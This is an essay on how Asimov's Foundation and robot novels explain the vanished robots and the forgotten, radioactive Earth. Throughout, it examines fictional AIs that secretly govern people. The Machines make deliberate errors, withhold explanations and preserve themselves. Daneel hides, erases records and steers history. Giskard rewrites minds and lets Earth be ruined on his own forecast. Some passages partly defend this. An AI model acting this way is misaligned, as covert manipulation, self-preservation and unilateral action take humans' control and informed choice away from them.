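# The hidden robots and the erased Earth in Asimov's Foundation novels

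## The novels, the robots and the two missing facts

Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) was an American writer whose best-known science fiction falls into two groups. His robot stories, which he began in 1940, are about machines with a built-in rule against hurting people. His *Foundation* stories, the first of which appeared in 1942, are about the collapse of an empire that covers the Milky Way and a plan to replace it. The two groups stayed separate until the 1980s, when Asimov joined them into a single history of the future some twenty thousand years long. This left a gap between the early part of the history, when people live alongside robots and know Earth as the planet their species came from, and the late part, when they have no robots and don't know where Earth is.

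The late galaxy's huge population makes both absences strange. Nearly twenty-five million planets are inhabited at the start of *Foundation* (1951). In chapter 1 of *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), the mathematician Hari Seldon gives each a billion inhabitants or more, for a total of at least about twenty-five quadrillion people. Yet no ordinary citizen owns a robot. Robots survive in old legends and on a few forgotten worlds.

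Earth, too, has been largely forgotten. The galactic table of planets has no entry under that name. Scholars disagree about which planet humanity came from, a dispute called the Origin Question, and documents that might settle it have vanished from the Galactic Library on Trantor, the Empire's capital. Golan Trevize, the hero of *Foundation and Earth* (1986), estimates in chapter 1 that people lost interest in Earth perhaps twenty thousand years before his time.

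### Seldon's mathematics and the two Foundations

The Empire is about twelve thousand years old when Seldon works out that it is dying. He uses psychohistory, which Asimov defines in the prologue to *Foundation's Edge* (1982) as "the science of human behavior reduced to mathematical equations". Although one person is unpredictable, the reactions of a crowd follow statistical rules, and the bigger the crowd, the more accurate the prediction. A physicist can similarly work out the pressure of a gas without following any one molecule. Psychohistory therefore needs an enormous population, which the Empire has.

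In *Prelude to Foundation*, the Emperor, Cleon I, summons Seldon just after he presents a conference paper and asks whether he can predict the future. Seldon replies that complex systems tend to be chaotic, so nobody can work out where they will end up from where they start, and that everyone had assumed human society was like this. He has shown that one can choose a starting point and a set of assumptions that suppress the chaos, which makes it possible to forecast in broad outline, with probabilities attached. He is careful to say that he has proved only that such a forecast could exist and has not yet made one.

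Seldon eventually predicts thirty thousand years of barbarism after the Empire falls. He sets up two groups to cut that to a thousand. The first Foundation, a colony of scientists on the remote planet Terminus, grows powerful through technology. The Second Foundation is a secret group on Trantor whose members can read and adjust minds, and it guards both Seldon's plan and the Galactic Library.

### Spacers, Settlers and two robots

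The robot novels take place far earlier. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), set about three thousand years from now, fifty planets belong to the Spacers, the first wave of emigrants from Earth. Spacers live very long lives, limit their population to about a hundred million per world, and depend on robot labour. Earth's eight billion people live packed into domed cities and resent robots.

Elijah Baley, a New York police detective, has to solve the murder of a Spacer roboticist with a partner the Spacers provide, R. Daneel Olivaw. The R stands for "Robot", but Daneel can pass for a man because the murdered roboticist built him in his own likeness. Baley at first suspects Daneel of the murder but later becomes his friend.

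By the time of *Robots and Empire* (1985), Baley is long dead and a second wave of emigrants, the Settlers, has left Earth. They colonise the galaxy without robots, and the Galactic Empire's citizens descend from them. The novel's other important robot is R. Giskard Reventlov, who can secretly sense and alter what people feel and think. He passes this power to Daneel before his own brain fails.

The Empire's citizens descend from the Settlers, who took no robots with them, and this partly explains why the robots are missing. It doesn't explain why nobody on millions of worlds went back to making robots in twenty thousand years, or where the surviving robots went. The reasons involve how robots affect the people they look after.

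### The Three Laws and the one above them

Asimov disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an analysis for computer professionals, quotes his complaint about that "dull hundred-times-told tale". Asimov's own robots have rules wired into their "positronic" brains, so that disobedience is normally a physical impossibility for them. According to the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s entry on the Laws of Robotics, he first set out the Three Laws formally in the story "Runaround" in March 1942. He credited them to his editor, John W. Campbell, who thought they were already implicit in the stories Asimov had brought him. A fourth, the Zeroth Law, arrived in 1985 and went in above the others. In order of priority the four now run:

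- Zeroth Law: a robot may not harm humanity, or let humanity come to harm by failing to act.
- First Law: a robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act, unless this would break the Zeroth Law.
- Second Law: a robot must do what human beings tell it to do, unless the order goes against either of the Laws above.
- Third Law: a robot must keep itself from being damaged or destroyed, so long as this breaks none of the other three.

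*Robots and Empire* has the standard example of the Zeroth Law at work. Kelden Amadiro, a Spacer roboticist, is about to destroy Earth's population when the robots Daneel and Giskard find him. Read strictly, the First Law forbids them to harm any human, including Amadiro. Under the Zeroth Law, protecting humanity takes priority over avoiding injury to one man, so Giskard alters Amadiro's mind. The strain of harming a human being for a benefit he cannot be sure of destroys Giskard's brain.

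Clarke collects passages from stories written before the Zeroth Law in which a robot may already hurt one person to save a larger number. In 1985 the new Law changed what a robot has to protect, from individual people to "humanity". That word might mean all the individual people added together, or something over and above them, as "the State" does, and Clarke finds both senses in the novel. Baley, on his deathbed, had told Daneel to think of a single life as one thread in a tapestry, and the idea helped Daneel towards the new Law.

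A human roboticist in *Robots and Empire* objects that one can point to an injured man, but no one can point to humanity or see it being hurt. A robot later answers that he can detect the combined hum of a whole planet's minds, and that one might imagine the same for the galaxy. This reply is weak, because detecting that a population exists is very different from knowing what will be good for it in five hundred years. The robots themselves seem to recognize the difficulty, since one complains that the new Law deals in "vague groups and probabilities" where the First Law deals with particular people.

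A robot that takes the Zeroth Law seriously therefore needs to forecast what will happen to very large populations, and psychohistory is a science for doing so. Daneel and Giskard already wish for something like it in *Robots and Empire*. Thousands of years later, in the first chapter of *Prelude to Foundation*, the Emperor asks his Chief of Staff, Eto Demerzel, to bring Seldon in. Demerzel, who is Daneel under a human name, has already located him. According to an entry on the reign in the *Encyclopedia Galactica*, an imaginary reference work that Asimov quotes at the head of the chapter, Demerzel kept himself out of the public record so carefully that historians know little about him.

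Asimov had already written about machines secretly guiding people. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* finds the Zeroth Law already implied, huge stationary computers manage Earth's economy and do people very small harms for the general good. Clarke notes that these machines also make deliberate mistakes so that people will keep believing that the machines are fallible and that humans still have a part to play.

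### Two orders of reading

Asimov did not plan his robot and *Foundation* books as one story. In his Author's Note to *Prelude to Foundation*, he recalled that when he wrote the first *Foundation* story he did not know he was starting a series, let alone one he would later combine with his robot stories. In his preface to *Foundation and Earth*, he still called the robot novels "another series". The events of his future history therefore happen in a very different order from the one in which he wrote them. The table lists the seven most relevant novels in story order, following the chronology in the Author's Note as reproduced in a Stack Exchange answer.

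| Story order | Novel | When it takes place | Published | Publication order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Caves of Steel* | About 3,000 years from now | 1954 (magazine serial 1953) | 3 |
| 2 | *The Robots of Dawn* | A few years later | 1983 | 5 |
| 3 | *Robots and Empire* | About two centuries after that | 1985 | 6 |
| 4 | *Pebble in the Sky* | Under the Galactic Empire, more than 10,000 years before *Foundation* | 1950 | 1 |
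| 5 | *Foundation* | As the Empire breaks up | 1951 | 2 |
| 6 | *Foundation's Edge* | About 500 years after the first Foundation began | 1982 | 4 |
| 7 | *Foundation and Earth* | Directly after *Foundation's Edge* | 1986 | 7 |

In story order, robots are a normal part of Spacer life through the first three books and have gone from ordinary life by the fourth. People remember Earth a little longer. In *Pebble in the Sky* it is a radioactive but well-known planet inside the Empire, and by *Foundation* scholars are arguing about where it was. People must have lost track of it at some point in the more than ten thousand years between those two books.

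Asimov wrote about a galaxy without robots in the 1940s and explained their absence some forty years later. The absence needed no explanation until he made Daneel's world the distant past of Seldon's. The lost Earth is an older puzzle, because *Foundation* already has an imperial official, Lord Dorwin, who dabbles in the Origin Question.

Asimov admitted in the same Author's Note that his future history was perhaps not completely consistent, because he had not planned it to be. When a book from 1950 contradicts one from 1985, a character may be lying or misinformed, but Asimov may equally have changed his mind.

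### The search for Earth

*Foundation and Earth* has three main travellers. Trevize, thirty-two, is a Councilman of Terminus with an unexplained gift for making the right decision on incomplete information. Janov Pelorat is an elderly scholar who has spent nearly all his adult life studying the myths and legends of Earth. Bliss, the young woman Pelorat has fallen in love with, belongs to Gaia, a planet whose people, wildlife and rocks share one mind and one memory. She can speak for the whole planet, as can any part of it with a strong enough share of the common consciousness. Gaians say "I/we/Gaia" where other people say "I". Daneel's influence led to the planet's founding.

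Trevize has recently chosen a mind of this kind as the future of the galaxy, and he dislikes his choice. He feels, though he cannot justify it, that finding Earth will tell him whether he was right. Dom, the old man who speaks for Gaia in the opening chapter, admits that the planet does not know where Earth is.

The story that follows is an adventure with a lot of talk. Publishers Weekly's review, *Foundation & Earth*, called the novel "a book-long colloquy about man's fate", in which the societies along the route serve as points in the argument between Trevize and Bliss. The novel has twenty-one chapters, from "The Search Begins" to "The Search Ends".

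Trevize finally meets Daneel on the Moon, near an Earth too radioactive to live on. Daneel's brain is failing, and he has secretly guided humanity for about twenty thousand years. Trevize learns that robots had a part in their own withdrawal from human sight, in hiding the influence they kept, and in deliberately removing information about Earth from libraries and other records.

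## How and why the robots withdrew from human society

In "Evidence" (1946), Asimov's robots already have a reason to hide, long before they have one to leave human society. Political opponents accuse Stephen Byerley, a candidate for mayor, of being a robot. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist of the early stories, thinks a robot would do the job well. In a passage reproduced in LitCharts' *Dr. Susan Calvin Quotes in I, Robot*, she says the Laws would make it incapable of tyranny, corruption or stupidity. She adds that it would step down after a decent term, even if it could live for ever, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them.

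Calvin is using a broad idea of harm that Asimov had set up earlier. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear because he can see how much the truth would upset them, and the First Law forbids him to cause that harm. If wounded pride counts as an injury, a robot that governs people has to keep them from finding out that it does.

### The Machines of "The Evitable Conflict"

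Asimov fully developed this idea in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). It is set in 2052, when Byerley has become World Co-ordinator. Each of Earth's four regions has a Machine, a computer bound by the Three Laws, that runs its economy. Deseret News' *Isaac Asimov on AI and robots* (2026), a retelling of the story, lists famine, waste and unemployment among the problems the Machines have eliminated.

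Then small things start to go wrong. According to LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict Summary & Analysis*, the Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden are underproducing and a hydroponics plant is laying people off. Byerley takes the problem to Calvin, and the rest is mostly conversation. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on fictional robots, calls the story almost a dramatised essay.

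Byerley suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, a movement of influential people who oppose the Machines, are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he wants to outlaw the Society. Calvin tells him such sabotage can't work, because the Machines treat people's responses to their instructions as data and allow for disobedience the next time. The Machines must therefore be making the errors deliberately. The managers and companies that lost jobs or control because of the errors had links to the Society.

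This looks like a breach of the First Law, since losing a job is a harm. Calvin answers that the Machines apply the Law to humanity as a whole. Under her questioning, Byerley agrees that economic dislocation harms humanity most, and reluctantly admits that its most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines. "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us," she concludes. The Machines have pushed a few dangerous people out of positions where they could do damage, using the mildest means that would work.

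The secrecy follows from the same Law. When Byerley asked a Machine about the errors, it answered that the matter admitted of no explanation. Calvin thinks it was refusing to give one, since it never claimed to have none. If people learned that the Machines were steering all human affairs rather than just answering questions, it would make them unhappy and hurt their pride. A Machine can't do that to people, so it has to stay silent, and Byerley and Calvin can only guess.

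Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it "never had any, really," and that people had always been at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces they didn't understand.

Calvin's reasoning depends heavily on the Machines' own judgment that losing them would be the worst thing that could happen to humanity. Nobody can check that judgment because the Machines won't discuss it. A faulty Machine might also produce odd results and decline to explain them. Calvin can rule this out only because she is certain that the Laws work.

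The machines may have withdrawn to avoid attack as well as to spare human pride. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), Calvin warns a colleague that all normal life resents domination, and resents it more when the one dominating seems inferior. She meant that robots resent people and that only the First Law restrains them. People who discovered that computers were managing them would presumably feel the same resentment, and no First Law would stop them from smashing the computers.

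Asimov gives Calvin the last word, and she finds the prospect wonderful. He seems to have had some sympathy with her view. *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025) argues that he treats central government as a good thing throughout his fiction, and quotes an essay in which he preferred a distant bureaucrat to the neighbourhood bully. But in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the Machines have shut themselves down, because people would have come to lean on them as a crutch.

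This worry differs from Calvin's. A machine that fears hurting people's pride can rule them forever as long as they never find out, but a machine whose help is itself harmful has to stop helping.

### What robot care did to the Spacers

The Spacers are Asimov's main evidence that robot help does damage. His diagnosis changed over thirty years, though, and so did his cure.

In chapter 9 of *The Caves of Steel* (1954), the Spacer scientist Han Fastolfe tells Baley that the Spacer worlds have become too stable, and that Spacers live so long that they don't want to risk their lives settling a new planet. As a remedy, he hopes that people from Earth will settle new planets and take robots with them. He calls this mixed culture of humans and robots C/Fe, from the chemical symbols for carbon and iron.

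*The Naked Sun* (1957) makes robots look harmful to human society. Solaria, the last of the fifty Spacer worlds to be settled, has about twenty thousand people and two hundred million robots, or ten thousand robots per person. Aurora has the next highest ratio, with fifty per person. Solarians live alone on huge estates, talk to one another through projected images and find another person's physical presence disgusting. In the last chapter, Baley reports to his government that Solarians have given up the tribe, meaning cooperation between individuals, and that all other human achievements depended on it. He also criticizes Earth's people for shutting themselves away from the galaxy in their domed Cities.

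The robots on Solaria obey all the Laws, and each thing they do helps somebody. But a person with ten thousand servants has little reason to cooperate with a neighbour, and over several generations the Solarians lose the habit. The First Law as Asimov first wrote it applies when a particular human being is hurt or about to be hurt, which isn't the case here. Only a robot that thinks about whole populations over centuries could notice the damage, and the Zeroth Law requires that kind of thinking.

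R. Giskard Reventlov, Fastolfe's mind-reading robot, does think this way. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), the Spacers disagree about who should settle the rest of the galaxy. Fastolfe's rival, Amadiro, wants to send robots that look like people to build new worlds, so that Aurorans can move in once the worlds are ready. Fastolfe wants humans to go, including people from Earth. Giskard sides with Earth, and he thinks the settlers should go without robots. In chapter 19 he admits to Baley that he committed the crime Baley has come to Aurora to solve, the shutdown of a humanlike robot named R. Jander Panell. He did it because Amadiro's side could have learned from Jander how to build more humanlike robots.

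*Robots and Empire* (1985) shows the result two centuries later. Fandom's *Robots and Empire* describes the Settlers as shunning robots and revering Earth almost religiously. By then they outnumber the Spacers, who, according to Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel*, never founded the new worlds they had wanted. Solaria appears to be empty of people, but the robots the Solarians depended on remain. They attack visitors because their owners taught them that only someone with a Solarian accent is human.

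Asimov shows the end of the decline in *Foundation and Earth* (1986). Aurora has no people, only packs of wild dogs. About twelve hundred Solarians survive, living underground. They have altered their bodies so that each has both sexes and can reproduce alone.

This explanation is persuasive as a story, but Spacers differ from Settlers in more than having robots. They also live longer and are fewer in number, and Fastolfe himself first blamed their long lives. Asimov never shows a short-lived, crowded society that keeps its robots, so a reader can't tell how much of the Spacers' decline the robots caused.

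Inaba (2023), in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, calls the case against the Spacers fragile. Since Asimov's later robots can learn and create, Inaba asks what is so bad about a future in which biological people decline and creative robots take the lead. The Spacers are bigoted towards the Settlers, but he doesn't think bigotry has to come with robots.

Inaba is also puzzled by how quickly Asimov dismisses Solaria. A small, stable, contented community on one planet is a possible goal for humanity, and someone who cares about average happiness might prefer it to an empire of quadrillions, though someone who cares about total happiness would want the empire. The robots also have reason to want a large population because psychohistory needs one, but Inaba doubts that it needs quadrillions. He thinks a better argument is that people spread over many worlds would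 develop more varied cultures. That would be a reason to settle other worlds, but it has little bearing on whether to bring robots.

Asimov may not have felt the need for an argument. In *Lectio praecursoria*, a talk introducing a dissertation on Asimov, Käkelä (2017) identifies human stagnation as a key crisis in Asimov's fiction. The usual solution is expansion into a new frontier, which Käkelä traces to the American idea of Manifest Destiny. A reader who shares that background will readily see the Settlers as the healthy ones, because they are pioneers and do their own work.

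### What people remember

Asimov's original *Foundation* trilogy doesn't mention robots. He brought them into the series with *Foundation's Edge* (1982), where characters discuss them (Folk-Williams, *Foundation's Edge by Isaac Asimov*). By the time of the story, the Spacers are ancient history, and the characters know of robots only through folklore.

In chapter 13 Trevize and Pelorat visit a university on the planet Sayshell, where a historian named Quintesetz tells them a local tradition about two waves of settlement from Earth. Only the first wave took robots. The robot worlds failed, and the people of the second wave filled the galaxy. This is a fair summary of the robot novels, but it leaves out Daneel and Giskard, and no robot in it makes any decisions.

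On Gaia, Dom tells a very different story in chapter 17. As robots became more advanced, they interpreted the First Law more and more generously and became humanity's protectors. People found their complete kindness unbearable, and more so once some robots learned to read minds and supervised even people's thoughts. The robots eventually became human enough to understand this resentment, and they decided that humanity would be better off looking after itself, however badly it did so.

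Dom's robots somehow step outside time and choose a version of history in which humans have the galaxy to themselves. Folk-Williams connects this part of the novel with *The End of Eternity*, a separate Asimov novel about people who tamper with history. The robots then switch themselves off to obey the First Law in what they take to be its truest sense.

*Prelude to Foundation* (1988), set on Trantor about five centuries before Dom speaks, adds two more memories of the robots. The people of Mycogen, a closed community that traces its descent from Aurora, hide a relic in their temple. In chapter 12 Hari Seldon risks his life to sneak in and finds that it is a metal robot that stopped working long ago. In chapter 14 Mother Rittah, an old fortune-teller in a poor district, tells him about a hero called Ba-Lee and his friend Da-Nee, who never died and will come back one day. These names are only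 slightly changed from Elijah Baley and Daneel after thousands of years, and her story later helps Seldon work out who Demerzel is.

Mother Rittah is closer to the truth than Dom, who has a whole planet's memory to draw on.

### Who left whom?

In the Sayshell tradition, the galaxy has no robots because people settled it without them and did well. In Dom's story, by contrast, the robots saw what they were doing to people and withdrew.

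The robot novels mostly support Sayshell's account. Chatterjee's *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 thesis on those novels, starts from Baley's hatred of robots in *The Caves of Steel*, an attitude fairly typical of New Yorkers. Baley gets over it, and Chatterjee takes his later friendship with a robot as Asimov's model of a hopeful future in which people and machines respect each other. But the people who settled the galaxy had made no such friendship, and they left their robots behind. On this evidence, humans rejected the robots, and did so without knowing anything about the Zeroth Law.

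But it is hard to be sure how freely the Settlers chose to go without robots, because Giskard wanted them to and could adjust what people felt. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, he used this power partly to stop anyone discovering it, and only Baley and the roboticist Vasilia Aliena ever worked out its extent. Dislike of robots was already common on Earth, so Giskard would have needed to do little more than leave it alone or encourage it slightly, and no Settler could have told which he had done.

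Dom's version fits the robots better than it fits the Settlers. Giskard and Daneel conclude that people need to manage without robots, for roughly the reason Dom gives. But his ending is wrong, because Trevize finds Daneel still active in *Foundation and Earth*. Dom may be repeating a legend that suited the robots. Asimov may also not have decided by 1982 to keep Daneel alive, since he published *Robots and Empire* three years later.

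The accounts are compatible if the robots disappeared in more than one way. The Settlers took none with them. The robots on the Spacer worlds lost their owners as those societies died out, and some were still on Aurora and Solaria, working or broken, when Trevize arrived. A few robots who could pass for human, Daneel above all, went on living among people. Only the robots around Daneel can really be said to have chosen to withdraw.

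That doesn't explain why nobody built new robots. In Bear, Benford and Brin's *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (1997), a panel discussion among three writers who were about to continue the series, the novelist David Brin asked why there is no mention of robots in fifteen thousand years, "when they were so easy to make on primitive ...". A prejudice might last a few centuries, but it would be remarkable for it to hold for the whole life of an empire on so many planets, each with its own inventors and labour shortages. Brin concluded that somebody must have been suppressing the invention, and he suspected the robots because they were secretly running the Empire.

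If Brin is right, the robots left and also took away people's chance to invite them back. Asimov doesn't say so in his own novels, which leave the missing inventors unexplained.

### Staying to watch

Inaba gives the clearest statement of the view that the robots chose to leave. He thinks that when Asimov returned to his old stories in the 1980s, he found in the Three Laws an explanation for why his galaxy had no robots, which he had never bothered to explain before. They were missing "because robots had erased themselves in the service of humans". Robots had been weakening the people they looked after, and a few had begun to act as kindly dictators. The robots gave up their place in society to push people into relying on themselves.

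This account leaves out the Settlers, who had already decided against robots, but it describes Daneel's motives well, and Inaba is interested in the trouble they cause him. The robots leave because their service harms people in the long run, but they also can't accept the risk that people, left alone, will decline or die out. So Daneel watches in secret and steps in when he thinks he must.

The wording of the Zeroth Law almost guarantees that the robots will go into hiding. A robot may not harm humanity, so if its care makes humanity weak, it has to withdraw. But it also may not let humanity come to harm by failing to act, so it can't go very far. If the Law had only the first half, it would have produced Dom's robots, who switch themselves off and leave people to manage. Daneel has to obey both halves, and hiding is the only way he has found to do it.

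Käkelä compares Asimov's heroes, who often act without anybody's permission, to the cowboy who saves the villagers. The cowboy is tolerable because he then leaves, and if he stayed to run the village he would start to look like a tyrant. Daneel leaves too, but he returns in secret. Greg Bear, another of the three novelists, calls him "a sort of one-robot Illuminati".

Inaba thinks the robots' continued watching largely undoes the point of their leaving. He writes that they lead human history even after they have gone, and conspire to keep people from knowing it. Humans believe they are an independent species that won the galaxy by its own efforts, when robots planned and guided the whole enterprise. He calls the combined saga "self-deceptive".

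Daneel's secret help can be defended to some extent. The harm on Solaria came from having ten thousand robots constantly at hand to do anything. An unnoticed rescue every few centuries gives people no reason to stop working, and the Settlers' descendants did clear the land and build the cities. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, an online essay on the later novels, suggests that once the robots have set up their system, they try to interfere as little as possible. If Daneel did no more than this, he would be protecting people from occasional dangers rather than tending to their daily needs.

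As the Emperor's Chief of Staff, Daneel steered Seldon towards psychohistory, and he had Gaia founded to test a model for the whole galaxy. People under this kind of guardian lose control over where their history is going, as the Spacers did, but they still have to work for a living and get none of the Spacers' comforts in exchange.

The same essay notes that characters who hear about the robots' guidance tend to find it oppressive. Calvin predicted this reaction in 1950 when she explained why the Machines kept quiet, and Daneel's secrecy depends on her reason as much as on Giskard's. He withdrew because robot help made people weak, but he stays hidden because the help continues and people would hate it if they knew.

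Käkelä finds the same pattern in much of Asimov's fiction. Managing a society causes resentment, and the solution is usually to hide the managers better rather than to give people a vote. Often a second set of managers is concealed behind the first. The Second Foundation secretly guides the first one, without knowing that Gaia and the robots are guiding events above it.

In the last chapter of *Foundation and Earth*, Daneel needs a human to confirm what should become of humanity, and he leaves the decision to Trevize. Inaba points out that Trevize's answer matches Daneel's suggestion.

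## How Earth became uninhabitable and was forgotten

Earth's ruin and the galaxy's ignorance of Earth have separate histories. In Asimov's early fiction, people forget the planet through lazy scholarship and prejudice, without any robot's involvement. He did not give a robot a part in making Earth uninhabitable until 1985, and in that version the damage still begins thousands of years before people lose track of where Earth is.

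### Lord Dorwin's hobby

The Origin Question began as a joke about bad scholarship in the story "Foundation", which *Astounding* magazine printed in May 1942 and which became "The Encyclopedists" in the 1951 book. Lord Dorwin, the Empire's Chancellor, visits Terminus some fifty years after the colony's founding and tells its mayor, Salvor Hardin, about his hobby, archaeology, and especially the Origin Question.

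Dorwin's candidates are real stars. Asimov Wiki's *A 61 cygni* lists them as Sol, three other systems in the same Sirius Sector (61 Cygni is one) and Arcturus. Asimov knew of claims, made as early as 1942, that 61 Cygni had planets, though nobody has confirmed any. Sol is Earth's sun, so Dorwin's list includes the right answer, but he has no reason to prefer it to the others.

Dorwin has been enjoying a book about eight hundred years old that departs from the usual view. In a scene that Reactor's *The Encyclopedia Galactica and the Enlightenment Roots of Asimov’s Foundation* (2019) discusses, Hardin asks whether he has gone to the planet in question himself. Dorwin, whose drawl Asimov spells out, calls this a "hopelessly wigamawolish method of getting anywheahs". He thinks the scientific method is to read the great archaeologists of the past, balance them against one another and decide which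 is probably correct.

The Reactor essay compares Lord Dorwin with Pliny the Elder, the Roman writer who compiled an encyclopedia mostly by copying from other people's books. A scholar who works this way can't learn anything his books leave out. Hardin sees the same "worship of the past" all over the galaxy and blames it for the Empire's decline.

Nobody needs to hide Earth from a man like Dorwin, because he will never go and look for it. His scene is a few pages of satire, and Asimov probably meant it more as an example of decadent science than as a mystery for later books to solve. Orson Scott Card's story "The Originist" (1989) also uses ordinary decay. As TV Tropes summarises it, a historian searching for humanity's origin spends enormous sums restoring decayed archives and gets almost nothing for his money.

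### Arvardan's unpopular theory

In *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), set long before Dorwin's visit, Earth is a minor province of the Empire, with a garrison and a governor called the Procurator. Very few people elsewhere believe it is humanity's first home. The archaeologist Bel Arvardan does, and he comes to Earth to look for proof.

Most of the galaxy's scholars think that humans evolved separately on many planets and later found that they could have children together. Wikifiction's *Radiation Hypothesis* (2020), a fan's essay on the novel, attributes this belief to prejudice: the galaxy despises Earth's people so much that nobody can imagine descending from them. Earth has rebelled against the Empire three times, and outsiders blame its radioactive ground for an illness they call Radiation Fever. Earth is so poor that the law requires the death of anyone who can't work, and of nearly everyone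 who reaches sixty. Even the Procurator, who admits that Earth has a few good people, calls it a pigpen.

Earth's real rulers are zealots who believe their own people are superior to everyone else. Arvardan's theory that people from Earth settled every other world must sound like the zealots' propaganda, which probably hurts his case.

Wikifiction objects that a galaxy with modern biology could not stay confused for long. Geneticists can already work out how humans spread across the globe and which ancient populations interbred, and they could do the same across planets even if every written record had vanished. Asimov was writing three years before the discovery of DNA's double helix, so he could hardly have foreseen this. This is a strong objection to the theory of separate evolution, since comparing genes would show that people on all the worlds share recent ancestors. But it wouldn't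 show where those ancestors had lived, which is what Trevize is trying to find out.

### The nuclear war that Asimov withdrew

Asimov's first explanation for Earth's radioactivity was nuclear war. Black Gate's *Isaac Asimov’s First Actual Novel* describes the Earth of his three early Empire novels as a backwater that has apparently been through one. The war is explicit in *The Stars, Like Dust* (1951), while *Pebble in the Sky* mostly leaves the reader to infer it. Its opening chapter, available on Random House Books' *Pebble in the Sky* page, strongly hints at it. Joseph Schwartz, a retired Chicago tailor, is out walking in the summer of 1949 and reflects that people are too good to start another atomic war. A laboratory accident then throws him thousands of years forward, to a planet with large radioactive areas.

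Many people expected such a war in the early 1950s, as Asimov Reviews points out, and Asimov only later saw that the physics was unreasonable. He explained the problem in *The Alternate Asimovs* (1986), a collection of his early drafts. A war violent enough to make the Earth's crust radioactive would have killed everything on the planet, but people still live there in *Pebble in the Sky*. Fallout also fades, and its most troublesome long-lasting ingredients, such as caesium-137, lose half their radioactivity about every thirty years, so little would remain after a thousand.

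Asimov needed a cause that worked slowly, left people time to escape and lasted thousands of years. *Robots and Empire* (1985) supplies one, a device that speeds up the decay of uranium throughout the planet's crust. It isn't much better as physics, since nobody knows a way to do this. Ansible's *Dangerous Thoughts* calls it an "unlikely mechanism" and suggests, as a joke, that the device was a bluff and the radiation really came from the robots, whose positronic brains would give off harmful rays whenever they thought hard.

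The books can give two explanations without contradiction if the characters in the earlier ones are mistaken. They live thousands of years after the event, with no record of what caused it, and might easily guess that it was a war.

### The device in the crust

By the time of *Robots and Empire*, Amadiro has failed to stop the Settlers. Levular Mandamus, an ambitious young colleague, proposes attacking Earth instead.

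Before acting against Earth, Mandamus checks his own ancestry. He is descended from Gladia Delmarre, a Spacer who had been Elijah Baley's lover, and Amadiro suspects that Mandamus is descended from Baley too. Early in the novel, Mandamus visits Gladia to ask her about it. Her evidence wouldn't satisfy Amadiro, but it convinces Mandamus that he isn't closely related to an Earthman. If he were, he couldn't have brought himself to strike at Earth.

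His weapon is the nuclear intensifier, a device that the Spacers and Settlers use to make fusion reactors explode. According to Fandom, he adapts it to act on Earth's crust, which contains much more uranium and thorium than the crusts of other planets. Both metals give off radiation as they slowly decay, and intensifiers on Earth could speed up the decay until the surface is too radioactive to live on. Amadiro supplies humanlike robots that have been in storage since the Spacers refused to use them to build new worlds. He sends them to Earth, where they can pass for people, to set up the intensifiers.

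Daneel and Giskard work this out slowly. They know that Amadiro's plan involves intensifiers, and they first assume he means to blow up Earth's fusion reactors. But Earth has hardly any. Sophia Quintana, an energy official, tells them that bad early experiences with nuclear fission made people there wary of all nuclear power. Then someone in a crowd fires a blaster at Giskard, and the gunman turns out to be one of Amadiro's robots. Under questioning, it shuts down while trying to say a phrase containing the word "mile".

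With Quintana's help they arrive at Three Mile Island, the site of a 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. Earth's people have almost completely forgotten the place because they disliked the memory of the accident. Asimov doesn't make much of this, but it is a small example of people forgetting part of their own planet's geography without robots causing it.

### Giskard's choice

When the robots reach the island, Amadiro and Mandamus are quarrelling about how fast the device should work. Mandamus wants Earth to become uninhabitable over a hundred and fifty to two hundred years. This would give people time to leave, and nobody would suspect the Spacers. Amadiro wants it done about ten times faster, because he can't bear the thought of anyone else destroying Earth, and he draws a blaster to get his way. Giskard knocks him unconscious and removes his memory of the affair.

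Mandamus then defends his life's work, telling the robots that the slow setting will benefit everyone. He says Spacers will stop feeling threatened by Earth, and Settlers will be free of their religious reverence for it. In *The Robots of Dawn and Robots and Empire*, Stoskopf (2019) summarizes his argument as a claim that the disaster will force Earth's people to emigrate and end the mystical hold that keeps Settlers from going further out. Mandamus doesn't believe this himself. He privately expects the Settlers to break apart and weaken once they lose the world that unites them.

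Giskard thinks the cover story is more likely to be true than the prediction behind it. He has watched Settlers treat Earth as a holy place, and he fears they will always look back to it. If Earth declines, he expects them to spread much faster and eventually form a Galactic Empire. So he lets Mandamus start the device at the slow setting and then wipes Mandamus's memory too. Daneel is the only remaining witness who knows what happened on the island.

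The speed setting matters morally. At the speed Amadiro wanted, a great many people would have had no time to leave, while at the slow one each generation could see the radiation rising and move. But Giskard had Mandamus in his power and could have stopped the device altogether. The First Law also covers inaction, so Giskard is not excused because Mandamus turned the dials. His only justification is the Zeroth Law, which requires a reliable forecast, and two intelligent observers on the island had just made opposite forecasts.

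The Spacers gave Giskard some evidence for his forecast, because they had shown him how people can become too attached to home to go anywhere else. The Settlers were evidence against it, because they had been spreading for two centuries, faster than the Spacers ever had, while still revering Earth. The harm to Earth was certain from the start. The Empire did come about, but nobody can say whether it needed Earth's ruin.

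Fandom's entry on Giskard traces his fatal breakdown to lingering doubt about letting Earth die, after a long series of crises. He also handled the abstractions of the Zeroth Law less well than Daneel, who had proposed it. A more confident robot might have made the same choice without damage, which is troubling for a law meant to restrain robots. Giskard's powers went to Daneel, who was better able to live with such decisions.

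### Clean soil and a new Earth

As the radiation rose, people left for the Settler worlds, and their descendants became ordinary citizens of the Empire. By the time Arvardan visits Earth in *Pebble in the Sky*, those who remain are poor and despised. The novel ends with hope that the Empire will bring in uncontaminated soil and restore the planet.

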